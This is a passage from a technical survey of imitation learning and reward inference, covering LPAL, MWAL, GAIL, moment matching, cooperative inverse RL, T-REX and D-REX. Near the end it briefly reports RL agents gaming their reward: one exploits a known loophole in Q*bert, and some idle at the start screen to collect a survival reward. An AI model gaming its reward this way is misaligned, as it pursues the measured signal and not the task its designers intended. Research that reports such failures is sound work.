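LPAL needs a variable for every state-action pair, and MWAL has to solve a full planning problem in every round. Neither is practical for a car that senses the road through hundreds of continuous readings. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) replaces the list of policies with a neural network. The method lets the network drive for a while and finds the permitted weights under which its driving compares worst with the demonstrator's. It then adjusts the network slightly to do better under those weights, and repeats. The learner needs no model of the environment, but it must be able to act in it. However, the method guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves.

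Ho and colleagues work with costs, but the objective is easier to compare with the original game when written in rewards. The learner minimises

D(π) = max over permitted w of [ w · μ_E − w · μ(π) ]

If the weights must be non-negative and add up to one, the smallest possible D is −v*, and a negative D means the learner beats the demonstrator under every permitted reward. If the weights can be any vector of length at most 1, D equals the distance between the two sets of feature expectations, so it is never negative and is zero only when they match exactly. The same algorithm can therefore exceed the demonstrator or only copy it, depending on which weights the designer permits.

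*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* tested the sign-restricted version only on gridworlds. There it reached at least 98% of LPAL's performance, and on a map of 65,536 states it took about 4 minutes, compared with 10 for LPAL. But the demonstrations again came from an optimal policy. The harder tests, including a driving task with 610 sensor inputs and human demonstrations, used the unrestricted version, which aims to match the demonstrator. They show that the method can train a neural network on a large problem, but not that it can outperform a demonstrator on one. Even the match was loose in places. The human who drove evasively averaged 150 km/h, while the learned policy averaged 110.

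A designer who is sure about most features but not all of them can mix the two versions with Syed's method, which lists both the doubtful feature and its negative. Syed proves that the optimal policy then matches the demonstrator exactly on that feature. The policy can still do better on the others, but v* drops to zero and no longer guarantees a gain.

### Linear programming since 2025

Junca and Leiva start from the same visit-count constraints but drop the sign restriction, letting the cost of each state-action pair be anything from −1 to 1. This change alone would force the learner to copy the demonstrator, so any improvement has to come from the designer's prior guess at the costs.

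Junca and Leiva tested this on a simulated shop that could stock up to 15 units. The true costs were 3 to order a unit and 0.5 to hold it, with a sale price of 15. The demonstrator behaved as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so kept too little stock. Given a guess of 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the sale price, the learner ordered the optimal amount except at the five highest stock levels. The guessed holding cost was much closer to the true one than the cost implied by the demonstrator's behaviour, so the guess supplied information that the demonstrations lacked. In a further test, the learner beat the demonstrator at every strength of the prior they tried, but there they had supplied the true costs as the guess.

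Kim and colleagues use linear constraints to test whether each reward is consistent with the declared limits on how far the demonstrators are from optimal. A reward passes if some list of state values meets two conditions. First, for every action in every state, the state's value must be at least the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, so the values are never lower than what the best policy could earn. Second, the return implied by these values must exceed each demonstrator's return by no more than that demonstrator's limit.

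Kim and colleagues' rewards are non-negative and add up to one across all state-action pairs. This resembles the sign assumption but provides none of the same information. With one feature per state-action pair, a policy can increase some features only by decreasing others, because the discounted visits always add up to the same total. No policy can beat the demonstrator on every feature, so Syed and Schapire's game would have a value of zero. Non-negative weights help only if the features themselves indicate what is good. In Kim and colleagues' method, the declared limits provide that information, though perhaps not completely. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it always satisfies the limits, and a solver may return it unless the designer adds a rule for choosing among the rewards that satisfy them.

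## Proofs of what cannot be promised without knowledge of the reward

A short proof shows that without the sign assumption, Syed and Schapire's game cannot guarantee an improvement over any demonstrator, and the learner's best strategy is to match the demonstrator on every feature.

### When the adversary can reverse any feature

A designer who is unsure of the sign of each feature's weight can include every feature along with its negative, as Syed does for a single doubtful feature. Syed and Schapire point out that if the designer also adds a feature that is always zero, the adversary can choose any reward that Abbeel and Ng allowed. The zero feature takes up the leftover weight when Abbeel and Ng's weights add up to less than one.

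Write dᵢ for the learner's lead over the demonstrator on feature i. On the reversed copy of that feature the lead is −dᵢ. The adversary puts all the weight on the smallest lead in the doubled list, so the learner's worst case is

minᵢ min(dᵢ, −dᵢ) = −maxᵢ |dᵢ|

This is never above zero, so v* ≤ 0. The earlier proof that v* ≥ 0 holds for any list of features, including a doubled one, so v* = 0. The worst case reaches zero only if every dᵢ is zero, so the best mixed policies are those whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's.

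The two-feature example, again with the demonstrator at (3,3), shows the change.

| Learner's policy | Lead on first feature | Lead on second feature | Worst case, both signs known | Worst case, neither sign known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,2) | +3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| (2,6) | −1 | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Equal mix, (4,4) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Copy of the demonstrator, (3,3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the signs are unknown, the adversary can choose a reward that makes either feature bad, so the mix that beat the demonstrator by 1 can now lose to it by 1. The learner then does best by copying the demonstrator, and v* falls from 1 to 0.

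If only the second feature's sign is unknown, mixing (6,2) and (2,6) in a 3:1 ratio gives (5,3). This matches the demonstrator on the second feature and gains 2 on the first, though v* is still zero.

### What a wrong sign costs

Guessing a feature's sign is riskier than leaving it open. Suppose the designer marks both features as good, but the first is bad and the second is irrelevant, so the true reward is minus the first feature. The equal mix at (4,4) then earns −4, while the demonstrator at (3,3) earns −3. The learner does worse than the demonstrator by 1, the same margin by which it was guaranteed to do better. The designer can't detect the mistake from the computation, because MWAL and LPAL calculate v* from the features as listed and still return 1.

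If the second feature is good and the bad feature accounts for a share a of the total weight, the learner's gain is (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a. The learner does worse than the demonstrator whenever a is greater than 1/2.

Syed and Schapire's theorem still holds in this case, but any policy would satisfy its guarantee. A wrong sign counts as representation error, the gap between the true reward and the closest permitted one. In a state where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the true reward is −1, but no permitted reward is below 0, so the gap is at least 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gap of 1 lowers the guarantee by 20, the full difference between the best and worst possible returns. Syed and Schapire therefore advise listing both a feature and its negative when the feature's sign is in doubt.

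### Moment matching

The zero-value proof assumes only one thing about the adversary, that it can choose −w whenever it can choose w, so the same reasoning applies when the adversary chooses from a rich class of functions instead of weights on a short list.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a large family of imitation methods as a game between a learner and a discriminator. The discriminator looks for the function of states and actions whose average total differs most between the learner's policy and the demonstrator's. These average totals are called moments, and feature expectations are one kind. Swamy and colleagues assume that the discriminator's class of functions contains the negative of each of its members and that the learner could, in principle, adopt the demonstrator's policy. Under these assumptions, the game has a value of zero.

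The imitation gap is the demonstrator's return minus the learner's. If a task lasts T steps and the learner solves the game to within an error of ε per step, the proven limit on this gap depends on which functions the learner matches. Some methods match rewards, and others match action values, the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a particular state and then following some policy.

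| What the learner matches | What it needs besides recordings | Order of the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Practice in the environment | εT |
| Action values in the demonstrator's states | Nothing | εT² |
| Action values in the learner's own states | Practice, and a demonstrator who answers questions | εhT |

The constant h is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator would need to recover from an arbitrary mistake. If recovery is quick, asking the demonstrator questions keeps errors from compounding. If a mistake is permanent, h can be as large as T and this advantage disappears.

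Behavioural cloning belongs in the second row, and Swamy and colleagues use the example of a cliff to show why its gap can grow with the square of T. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner could step off the cliff with probability 0.1 in the first state and copy perfectly everywhere else, since its average error over the 100 recorded states would be 0.001. If it falls, it loses about 1 on every remaining step, so its expected loss is about 10.

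Matching rewards has the tighter limit but requires a harder search. In a branching task with five actions and 20 steps, a learner matching rewards may have to search about 10¹⁴ action sequences, while one matching action values makes only 100 separate choices.

The learner's possible advantage over the demonstrator is also bounded. If the true reward is in the class, a learner that matches rewards to within ε can outperform the demonstrator by at most 2εT, because the discriminator can flip the sign of any function. With the numbers above, that is 0.2 on a scale from −100 to 100. More training reduces ε and therefore lowers this maximum.

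The designer can still influence the result by choosing the functions. In a toy test, Swamy and colleagues had a drone learn from a demonstrator who dodged trees sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A learner that matched the average action flew straight into a tree. A learner whose functions depended only on whether the drone swerved, not on the direction, got through the forest.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

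The best-known method of this symmetric kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) began by proving that if a learner infers a reward without any restriction and then optimises it, the resulting policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does. (They write in terms of costs, which are negative rewards.)

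The proof treats imitation as the constrained problem of choosing the most random policy whose visit counts, the x(s,a) of LPAL, all equal the demonstrator's. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the optimum would change if the constraint were slightly relaxed, and these multipliers are the inferred costs. Optimising under them therefore leads back to the demonstrator's visit counts. When nothing restricts the inference, inferring a reward is thus an indirect way of copying the demonstrator, although it is sometimes presented as a way to do better.

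Exact matching is impractical in large problems because a finite set of recordings leaves most visit counts at zero. GAIL instead trains a neural network classifier to distinguish the state-action pairs the learner generates in the environment from the demonstrator's. The learner then adjusts its policy to make its pairs harder to distinguish, and the two steps repeat. If the classifier is perfect, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of state-action pairs, a measure of difference that is zero only when the distributions are identical.

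Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrators they had trained on the true costs. On the harder tasks, which involved simulated bodies with many joints, GAIL almost always achieved at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where random actions score zero. On a walking humanoid it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. These are good results for copying, but the demonstrators had little room for improvement, so the tests could not have shown much of a gain over them.

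The same experiments included Syed and Schapire's sign-restricted game, trained by policy gradients. On three simple tasks it mostly came close to the demonstrator. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, both it and feature matching did consistently worse than choosing actions at random. Ho and Ermon had warned that such methods fail unless someone designs the features very carefully, because doing well under every permitted reward guarantees nothing if the true reward isn't among them. GAIL avoids this problem by considering a far larger class of rewards, but this also removes any guaranteed gain over the demonstrator.

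### How much data it takes to match a demonstrator

Even matching a demonstrator can take a great deal of data if the reward could be anything. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that for any learner with N recordings there is some task, with |S| states and T steps, on which its expected shortfall is at least of order

|S| T² / N

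With 100 states and 50 steps, getting within 1 of the demonstrator's return requires about 250,000 recordings in the worst case, ignoring constants, because in states missing from the recordings the learner doesn't know what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads. The bound holds even if the learner can practise for N episodes and ask the demonstrator what to do along the way. Behavioural cloning achieves this bound when the demonstrator is deterministic, so no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

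Knowing how the environment responds does help. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a method that copies the demonstrator in states covered by the recordings and uses the known transition probabilities to plan for the rest. For a deterministic demonstrator, its shortfall is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/N, which reduces the number of recordings needed in the example to about 35,000. Their lower bound on the shortfall in this setting is |S|T/N, which corresponds to about 5,000 recordings.

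Syed and Schapire's formula for the number of recordings doesn't include the number of states. Their learner is given the transition probabilities, and only k reward weights are unknown, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues let the reward be any function of state, action and time. If the feature list is right, a short one therefore reduces the data needed and makes it possible to outperform the demonstrator.

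### When asking the demonstrator helps

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why questions often help in practice even though they don't help in the worst case. Interaction here means that the learner acts in the environment and asks what the demonstrator would do in the states it reaches. The learner never sees rewards, and its goal is to come within ε of the demonstrator's return.

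Their answer depends on what the learner can represent. Suppose it has a set of candidate functions, and the only guarantee is that the set contains the right one. The table shows when the data needed grows with the logarithm of the set's size rather than with the number of states.

| The set contains | Recordings only | Recordings replaced by questions in the learner's own states |
|---|---|---|
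| The true reward | No | No |
| The demonstrator's action values | No | Yes |
| The demonstrator's policy | Yes | Yes |

A learner that can represent the demonstrator's policy can learn from recordings alone. But a small network may be unable to reproduce every choice a large network makes, even if it could estimate roughly how good each action is. Such a learner benefits from asking the demonstrator questions. In one proof, the set contains just two candidate value functions, yet a learner with only recordings still needs data in proportion to the number of states.

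The first row is the most relevant to beating a demonstrator. In that proof, the set contains only the true reward, so the learner knows the reward exactly. It still can't efficiently match the demonstrator, because it knows which states are worth reaching but not which actions lead to them. A designer who supplies the reward, or the signs of the features, must therefore also supply a model of the environment or give the learner enough practice to build one.

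Viano and colleagues tested the idea in four standard simulated tasks. The demonstrators' network layers had 64 units, and the learners' had between 2 and 64. With 64 units, all the policy-copying methods did well. They did worse as the number of units fell, while the new method, OVI, still performed well with 2. In a separate constructed task, OVI reached the demonstrator's return, although its behavior did not become more like the demonstrator's during training.

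Viano and colleagues guarantee only a limit on how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator. Their game doesn't rule out a gain, though, because its set of functions need not include the negative of each function. If the set contained only the demonstrator's true action values, the learner would move towards choosing the highest-valued action in each state. This is the classical policy-improvement step in reinforcement learning, which never lowers the return and can raise it above a poor demonstrator's. The extra information would then be the action values, which are rarely available without the reward.

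### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A learner without a reward might try to infer one from the recordings, but as Gammelli and colleagues note, several rewards can produce the same optimal policy. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which policy is best. The learner can also resolve some of the ambiguity if it can watch an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments.

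The ambiguity is worse if the demonstrator makes mistakes, and a learner can outperform only a demonstrator who does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. A learner sees only the behaviour and must infer both the reward and the planner from it.

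Their first theorem is that any reward at all is compatible with any behaviour. For the proof, take a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour. This is trivial, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd explanations:

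- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always fails.

Each of the absurd explanations takes only a few more lines of code than a description of the behaviour itself. No correct explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

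A similar argument shows that a sensible explanation has an opposite of nearly equal complexity. This opposite reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of any reward it is given. The two changes cancel, and the behaviour stays the same.

The two-feature example contains such a pair. If both features are good and equally important, the demonstrator at (3,3) earns 3 while the other two policies earn 4, so the demonstrator has chosen the worst policy. If both features are bad, the demonstrator earns −3 while the others earn −4, so it has chosen the best. The recordings are identical in both cases. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is competent will copy it, and one that assumes the features are good will move to (4,4).

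Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more recordings would not help. They also apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the learner picks, some compatible reward makes its shortfall from optimal at least half the largest possible shortfall.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic account of human bias would have to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

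These results don't rule out learning from imperfect people. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Syed and Schapire's sign assumption is a good example, because it rules out the reversed reward directly, without any theory of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Another example is the limit that Kim and colleagues declare on how far each demonstrator is from optimal.

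### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Suppose a learner has somehow inferred a reward that is nearly right. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out how accurate it has to be. Call the best possible true return J*, and the average true return of the demonstrations J_D. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrations on average if

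J* − J_D > Δ + 2e/(1 − γ)

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, e is the reward error, the largest difference between the inferred and true rewards in any state. Δ is the planning error, the largest difference in any feature total between the best policy under the true reward and the learner's policy. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer.

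The proof measures how far the learner itself is from the best policy:

1. Split the true reward into the inferred reward plus an error. The learner's shortfall then has two parts, one from the inferred reward and one from the errors.
2. The first part is the weights times the differences in feature totals. Given the limit on the weights, it is at most Δ.
3. The second part is the total error along the best policy minus the total error along the learner's. Each total lies between −e/(1 − γ) and e/(1 − γ), so the difference is at most 2e/(1 − γ).
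4. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than the sum of these two limits, the learner is closer to the best policy than the demonstrator is, and so earns more.

With a planning error of 0.5, a reward error of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.5. The condition then holds only if the demonstrator's return is more than 1.5 below the best possible return. If the demonstrator is very good, the condition cannot be met unless the inferred reward is almost perfect.

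The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary. If the learner finds the best policy for its inferred reward, the first part of its shortfall can't be positive, because the truly best policy can't score higher than the learner's under that reward. The planning term then disappears, and a shortfall of more than 1 is enough. In the two-feature example with equal true weights, the best return is 4 and the demonstrator earns 3, so the inferred reward would have to be within 0.05 of the true one in every state.

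Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, because the demonstrator's shortfall and the reward error both depend on it. So does the planning error in its original form, since it refers to the policy that is best under the true reward. The theorem still explains when to expect success: the demonstrator must be bad enough, and the inferred reward good enough, for the shortfall to outweigh the reward error. Replacing J_D with the best demonstration's return applies the theorem to the best demonstration instead of the average, but makes the condition harder to meet.

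Recordings of good behaviour may not make the reward error small. Brown and colleagues give an example with three actions, one leading to a good outcome, one to a poor outcome and one to a disaster. A perfect demonstrator always takes the first. A reward of 1 for the good outcome and 0 for the other two fully explains this behaviour, but if the good option later becomes unavailable, a learner using that reward has no reason to choose the poor outcome over the disaster.

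A ranking of all three outcomes would remove the mistake. This partly motivates the ranking-based algorithms that Brown and colleagues later tested. In an idealised calculation, each randomly chosen correct comparison eliminates half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons eliminate more than 99% of them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such random comparisons are not feasible in practice.

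### A demonstrator who teaches on purpose

So far the demonstrator has done the task, well or badly, while the learner watched. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a game in which a human demonstrator knows that a robot is learning. Both players receive the human's reward, so neither is an adversary, but only the human knows what the reward is. The human may do the task less well if this teaches the robot more.

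In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A person who just does the task well makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this expert behaviour concludes that θ is below one half, with an average of a quarter, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the person values both equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 during the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

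The same calculation gives the range of θ in which teaching is better. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ was exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that in some games, the best way to teach a robot that expects expert demonstrations is to give it a non-expert one. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert behaviour.

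The experiment used a simulated robot that had to find rewarding places on a grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered while the robot inferred the reward. In the second half, the robot acted alone from a random starting point. The simulated person was either an expert, who went directly to the most rewarding place and stayed there, or a teacher, who gave up some reward so that the feature totals along the path would be closer to what the robot would expect from someone with that reward. In one example, this meant visiting both of the good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot performed better and inferred the reward more accurately with the teacher than with the expert.

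The robot did best when it expected the person to be good but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfection, many different rewards would have led to the same path, so the person couldn't signal which was right.

The experiment had no human participants, and its simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was using. Real users may teach badly or guess wrongly about how the robot learns. The theorem does not depend on such evidence, and it affects how to interpret claims of outperforming a demonstrator. Someone who is teaching may deliberately earn less reward than they could, so a learner that earns more than the demonstration did is not necessarily better at the task than the person. A learner that copies the demonstration will also give up that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing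 the robot with the best policy for the true reward, but this is possible only in a simulation where that reward is known.

### Christiano on the limits of mimicry

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a different way for the demonstrator to adapt. He reads Abbeel and Ng's method as a contest between a learner and a classifier meant to recognise the human, much as in GAIL. He agrees that such a learner will never do better than its demonstrator, and adds that it will reproduce every quirk the features can measure.

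Christiano thinks the more serious problem is that imitating someone can be harder than doing the task. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. The classifier may learn to identify humans by the stars they collect, so the learner spends its time trying to reach stars and scores very little, even if it could have matched the human's score another way. Christiano suggests that the human should find out which behavior distinguishes them from the learner and stop doing it. Here the human would play for a high score without collecting stars, and the classifier would have to train again on the new demonstrations.

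Christiano also disputed the common view that mimicry can't lead to performance beyond human level. Demonstrators can use AI systems while they demonstrate, and a person with such help may perform far better than anyone could alone. A learner that matches this assisted demonstrator would outperform every unaided human, but not the assisted one. Christiano suspected that this approach could make full use of AI systems' abilities, but called it "a big open question".

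## Simulations with artificial demonstrators

Syed and Schapire tested their game in a small driving simulator, where the learner steers a car through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1, depending on which of three speeds the car is travelling at. The collision feature is 0 while the car touches another car and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. Higher values are better for every feature.

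The simulations used two artificial demonstrators. The "fast" one drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" one drove as slowly as possible and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The table compares MWAL with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
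| MWAL, fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching copied both the bad driver and the fast driver, including their collisions, while MWAL improved on both. A car that goes at medium speed, stays on the road and hits nothing beats the bad driver on all three features, so the game value is positive in that case. With the fast driver, the game value is zero because no policy can drive faster, but MWAL still cut collisions by more than half.

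The last two rows are identical, so the recordings of the bad driver made no visible difference to how the learner drove. All of the improvement came from the feature list. That list was also the measure of improvement, and by the bad driver's own standard MWAL's car failed completely.

Even the choice of medium speed is partly a result of the algorithm. Without a demonstrator, the collision and off-road features never average more than 1/2 and the speed feature never averages less than 1/2, so putting weight on speed doesn't help the adversary. A slow car that hit nothing and stayed on the road would have had the same worst-case value. MWAL produced a faster policy because its weight on speed never quite reached zero.

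### Learning a reward from a ranking

The sign assumption is easy to satisfy with three hand-made features. It is hopeless for a video game seen as raw pixels, where nobody can say whether more of one particular pixel is better. In 2019, Brown and colleagues replaced the signs with a ranking. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), needs demonstrations that someone has sorted from worst to best, and it works as follows:

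1. Take two demonstrations, A and B, where B ranks higher. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and adding these up gives the totals J(A) and J(B).
2. Turn the totals into a probability that B is the better one: P = exp J(B) / (exp J(A) + exp J(B)).
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, −ln P, and repeat with many other pairs.
4. Keep the finished network fixed and use reinforcement learning to find a policy that collects as much of its reward as possible.

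Suppose the network gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 3. Then P is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, P drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any single demonstration perfectly, gives P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so training moves away from it.

A dozen demonstrations contain only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. T-REX therefore cuts short snippets from the demonstrations and labels each pair of snippets by the ranks of the demonstrations they came from. Some labels are wrong because a good demonstration has bad moments, but there are thousands of labels. For most of the Atari games, the snippet from the better demonstration also had to start no earlier than the other one, which favours rewards that rise as a game progresses.

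The loss sets no upper limit on how highly a behaviour can be rated. In Breakout, for example, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and better games leave fewer bricks standing. A network that has linked missing bricks to rank will give a higher total to a game with more bricks gone than in any recording. The learner can then raise its total by going past the best demonstration, as long as the link between missing bricks and rank holds beyond the recorded games.

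#### What T-REX achieved

Brown and colleagues used partially trained agents as demonstrators. They trained the agents on the true score with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, saved copies during training, and recorded those copies playing. They made 12 recordings for each of eight Atari games and ranked them by true score. They hid the score display from the network.

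T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It averaged 221 points in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in the racing game Enduro, where the best scored 84. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Among the baselines of the time, a form of behavioural cloning scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL scored above it in only one.

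Brown and colleagues also tested three simulated robots whose task was to run forward. With the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, T-REX outran the best demonstration at every level of demonstrator skill. With the four-legged Ant, it did worse than the demonstrator at one of two levels. On runs much better than those the network was trained on, the learned reward matched the true reward less closely for Ant than for the other two robots. This fits the sufficient condition for extrapolation, which requires a small reward error.

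T-REX doesn't need a perfect ranking. On Hopper, it tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Paid online workers who compared videos of the Atari recordings chose correctly between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX trained on their choices still outperformed the demonstrator in five games out of eight. For the robots, sorting the recordings by when the agent made them worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. But the agent was training on the true reward, so the order of its attempts contained information about that reward. Sorting by time would give a misleading ranking for a person who practises without improving.

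### Making a ranking out of noise

Sorting demonstrations is tedious, and recordings of similar quality are hard to sort. Brown and colleagues removed this step in a second method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which makes bad demonstrations on purpose:

1. Clone the demonstrator from unsorted recordings.
2. Let the clone act, but with probability ε replace its action with a random one. Do this at several levels of ε.
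3. Rank the resulting recordings by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and optimise it.

The ranking is right if more noise means worse behaviour. In a simplified model, the clone picks the best action with probability β in every state, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. Over T steps, it makes about T(1 − β(1 − ε)) mistakes. With β = 0.6 and T = 1,000, that is 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 when every action is random. Brown and colleagues tested this assumption on nine tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

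D-REX in effect uses noise to estimate the signs that Syed and Schapire's designer had to know. A feature that becomes rarer with noise is probably good, one that becomes more common is probably bad, and one that stays the same probably doesn't matter. However, MWAL improved on the bad driver in the first simulation by the designer's standard, while D-REX would improve by the driver's own. Noise would presumably make that driver hit fewer cars, so D-REX would treat collisions as good and try to cause more of them.

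Brown and colleagues describe D-REX as the first method to go significantly beyond a demonstrator without extra supervision or side information. This is nearly true, though the method makes the weak assumption that the demonstrator is better than random. They also added four recordings in which the player does nothing for the Atari games, and ranked them below everything else. Without these recordings, the learned reward function often gave the agent a small reward for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that adding the recordings introduces some domain knowledge.

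#### The scores

The demonstrators were again partly trained PPO agents, this time chosen to perform clearly better than random play but clearly worse than a fully trained agent. D-REX received one recording for each robot task and ten for each Atari game. The last column of the table shows the results of a control experiment on the Atari games, in which the agent received a reward of 1 at every step.

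| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Change | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | +77% | |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | +418% | |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | +226% | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | +61% | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | +85% | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −168% | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | +2,552% | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | +11% | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | +21% | 624 |

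D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In six of the seven Atari games, its lowest score was also higher than the demonstrator's lowest.

These figures somewhat overstate how well D-REX performs. Each is from the best of three training runs, which Brown and colleagues chose by true score. Someone who used D-REX because they had no true score couldn't choose a run this way. The results also varied a lot within a run. On Hopper, the average was 2,072 and the standard deviation across trials was 1,574.

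Brown and colleagues report an average gain of 39% on the Atari games, leaving out Q\*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole. Without Beam Rider, the average falls to about 2%. Pong lowers the average just as much as Beam Rider raises it, and a percentage means little there because Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Leaving out both games gives about 44%. With only six games and two extreme values, the average isn't very informative, and the results for individual games are a better guide.

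GAIL, which is trained only to match the demonstrator, scored 2,700 on Hopper, higher than D-REX and more than twice the best demonstration's score. This is consistent with matching theory, because an imperfect match can score above the demonstrator as well as below. So a score above the best demonstration isn't enough to show that a method has inferred what the demonstrator wanted.

#### How far survival alone goes

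Brown and colleagues ran the constant-reward experiment because they pass the learned reward through a function that keeps it positive. An agent therefore always earns something by staying alive, and Atari players who live longer usually score more. An agent with a constant reward learns only to prolong the game, without learning anything from the demonstrations.

A constant reward was enough to beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games, including the two with the largest gains. It produced about two thirds of D-REX's improvement over the best demonstration in Beam Rider and about three quarters in Q\*bert. In Pong it did better than D-REX, though both did worse than the demonstrator.

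In Enduro and Seaquest, by contrast, a player can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing. Training on the constant reward gave scores of 0 and 1 in these games, while D-REX beat the best demonstration. In Space Invaders, the constant reward led to a score well below the best demonstration, but D-REX exceeded it. These three games, with gains of 85%, 11% and 21%, are the best Atari evidence that D-REX learned something useful from its demonstrators, though the gains are much smaller than those in Beam Rider and Q\*bert.

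### A game between a policy and a reward

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) treats learning from rankings as a game between two players. One is a policy trained to collect as much reward as possible. The other chooses the reward, with the sole aim of agreeing with a given set of rankings, so one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

The simplest set contains a single ranking, which puts the demonstrator above the learner. The reward player then tries to assign a fixed number k to whatever the demonstrator does and 0 to whatever the learner does. Where the two overlap it has to compromise, and the best compromise for an action a in state s is

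R(s,a) = k · ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

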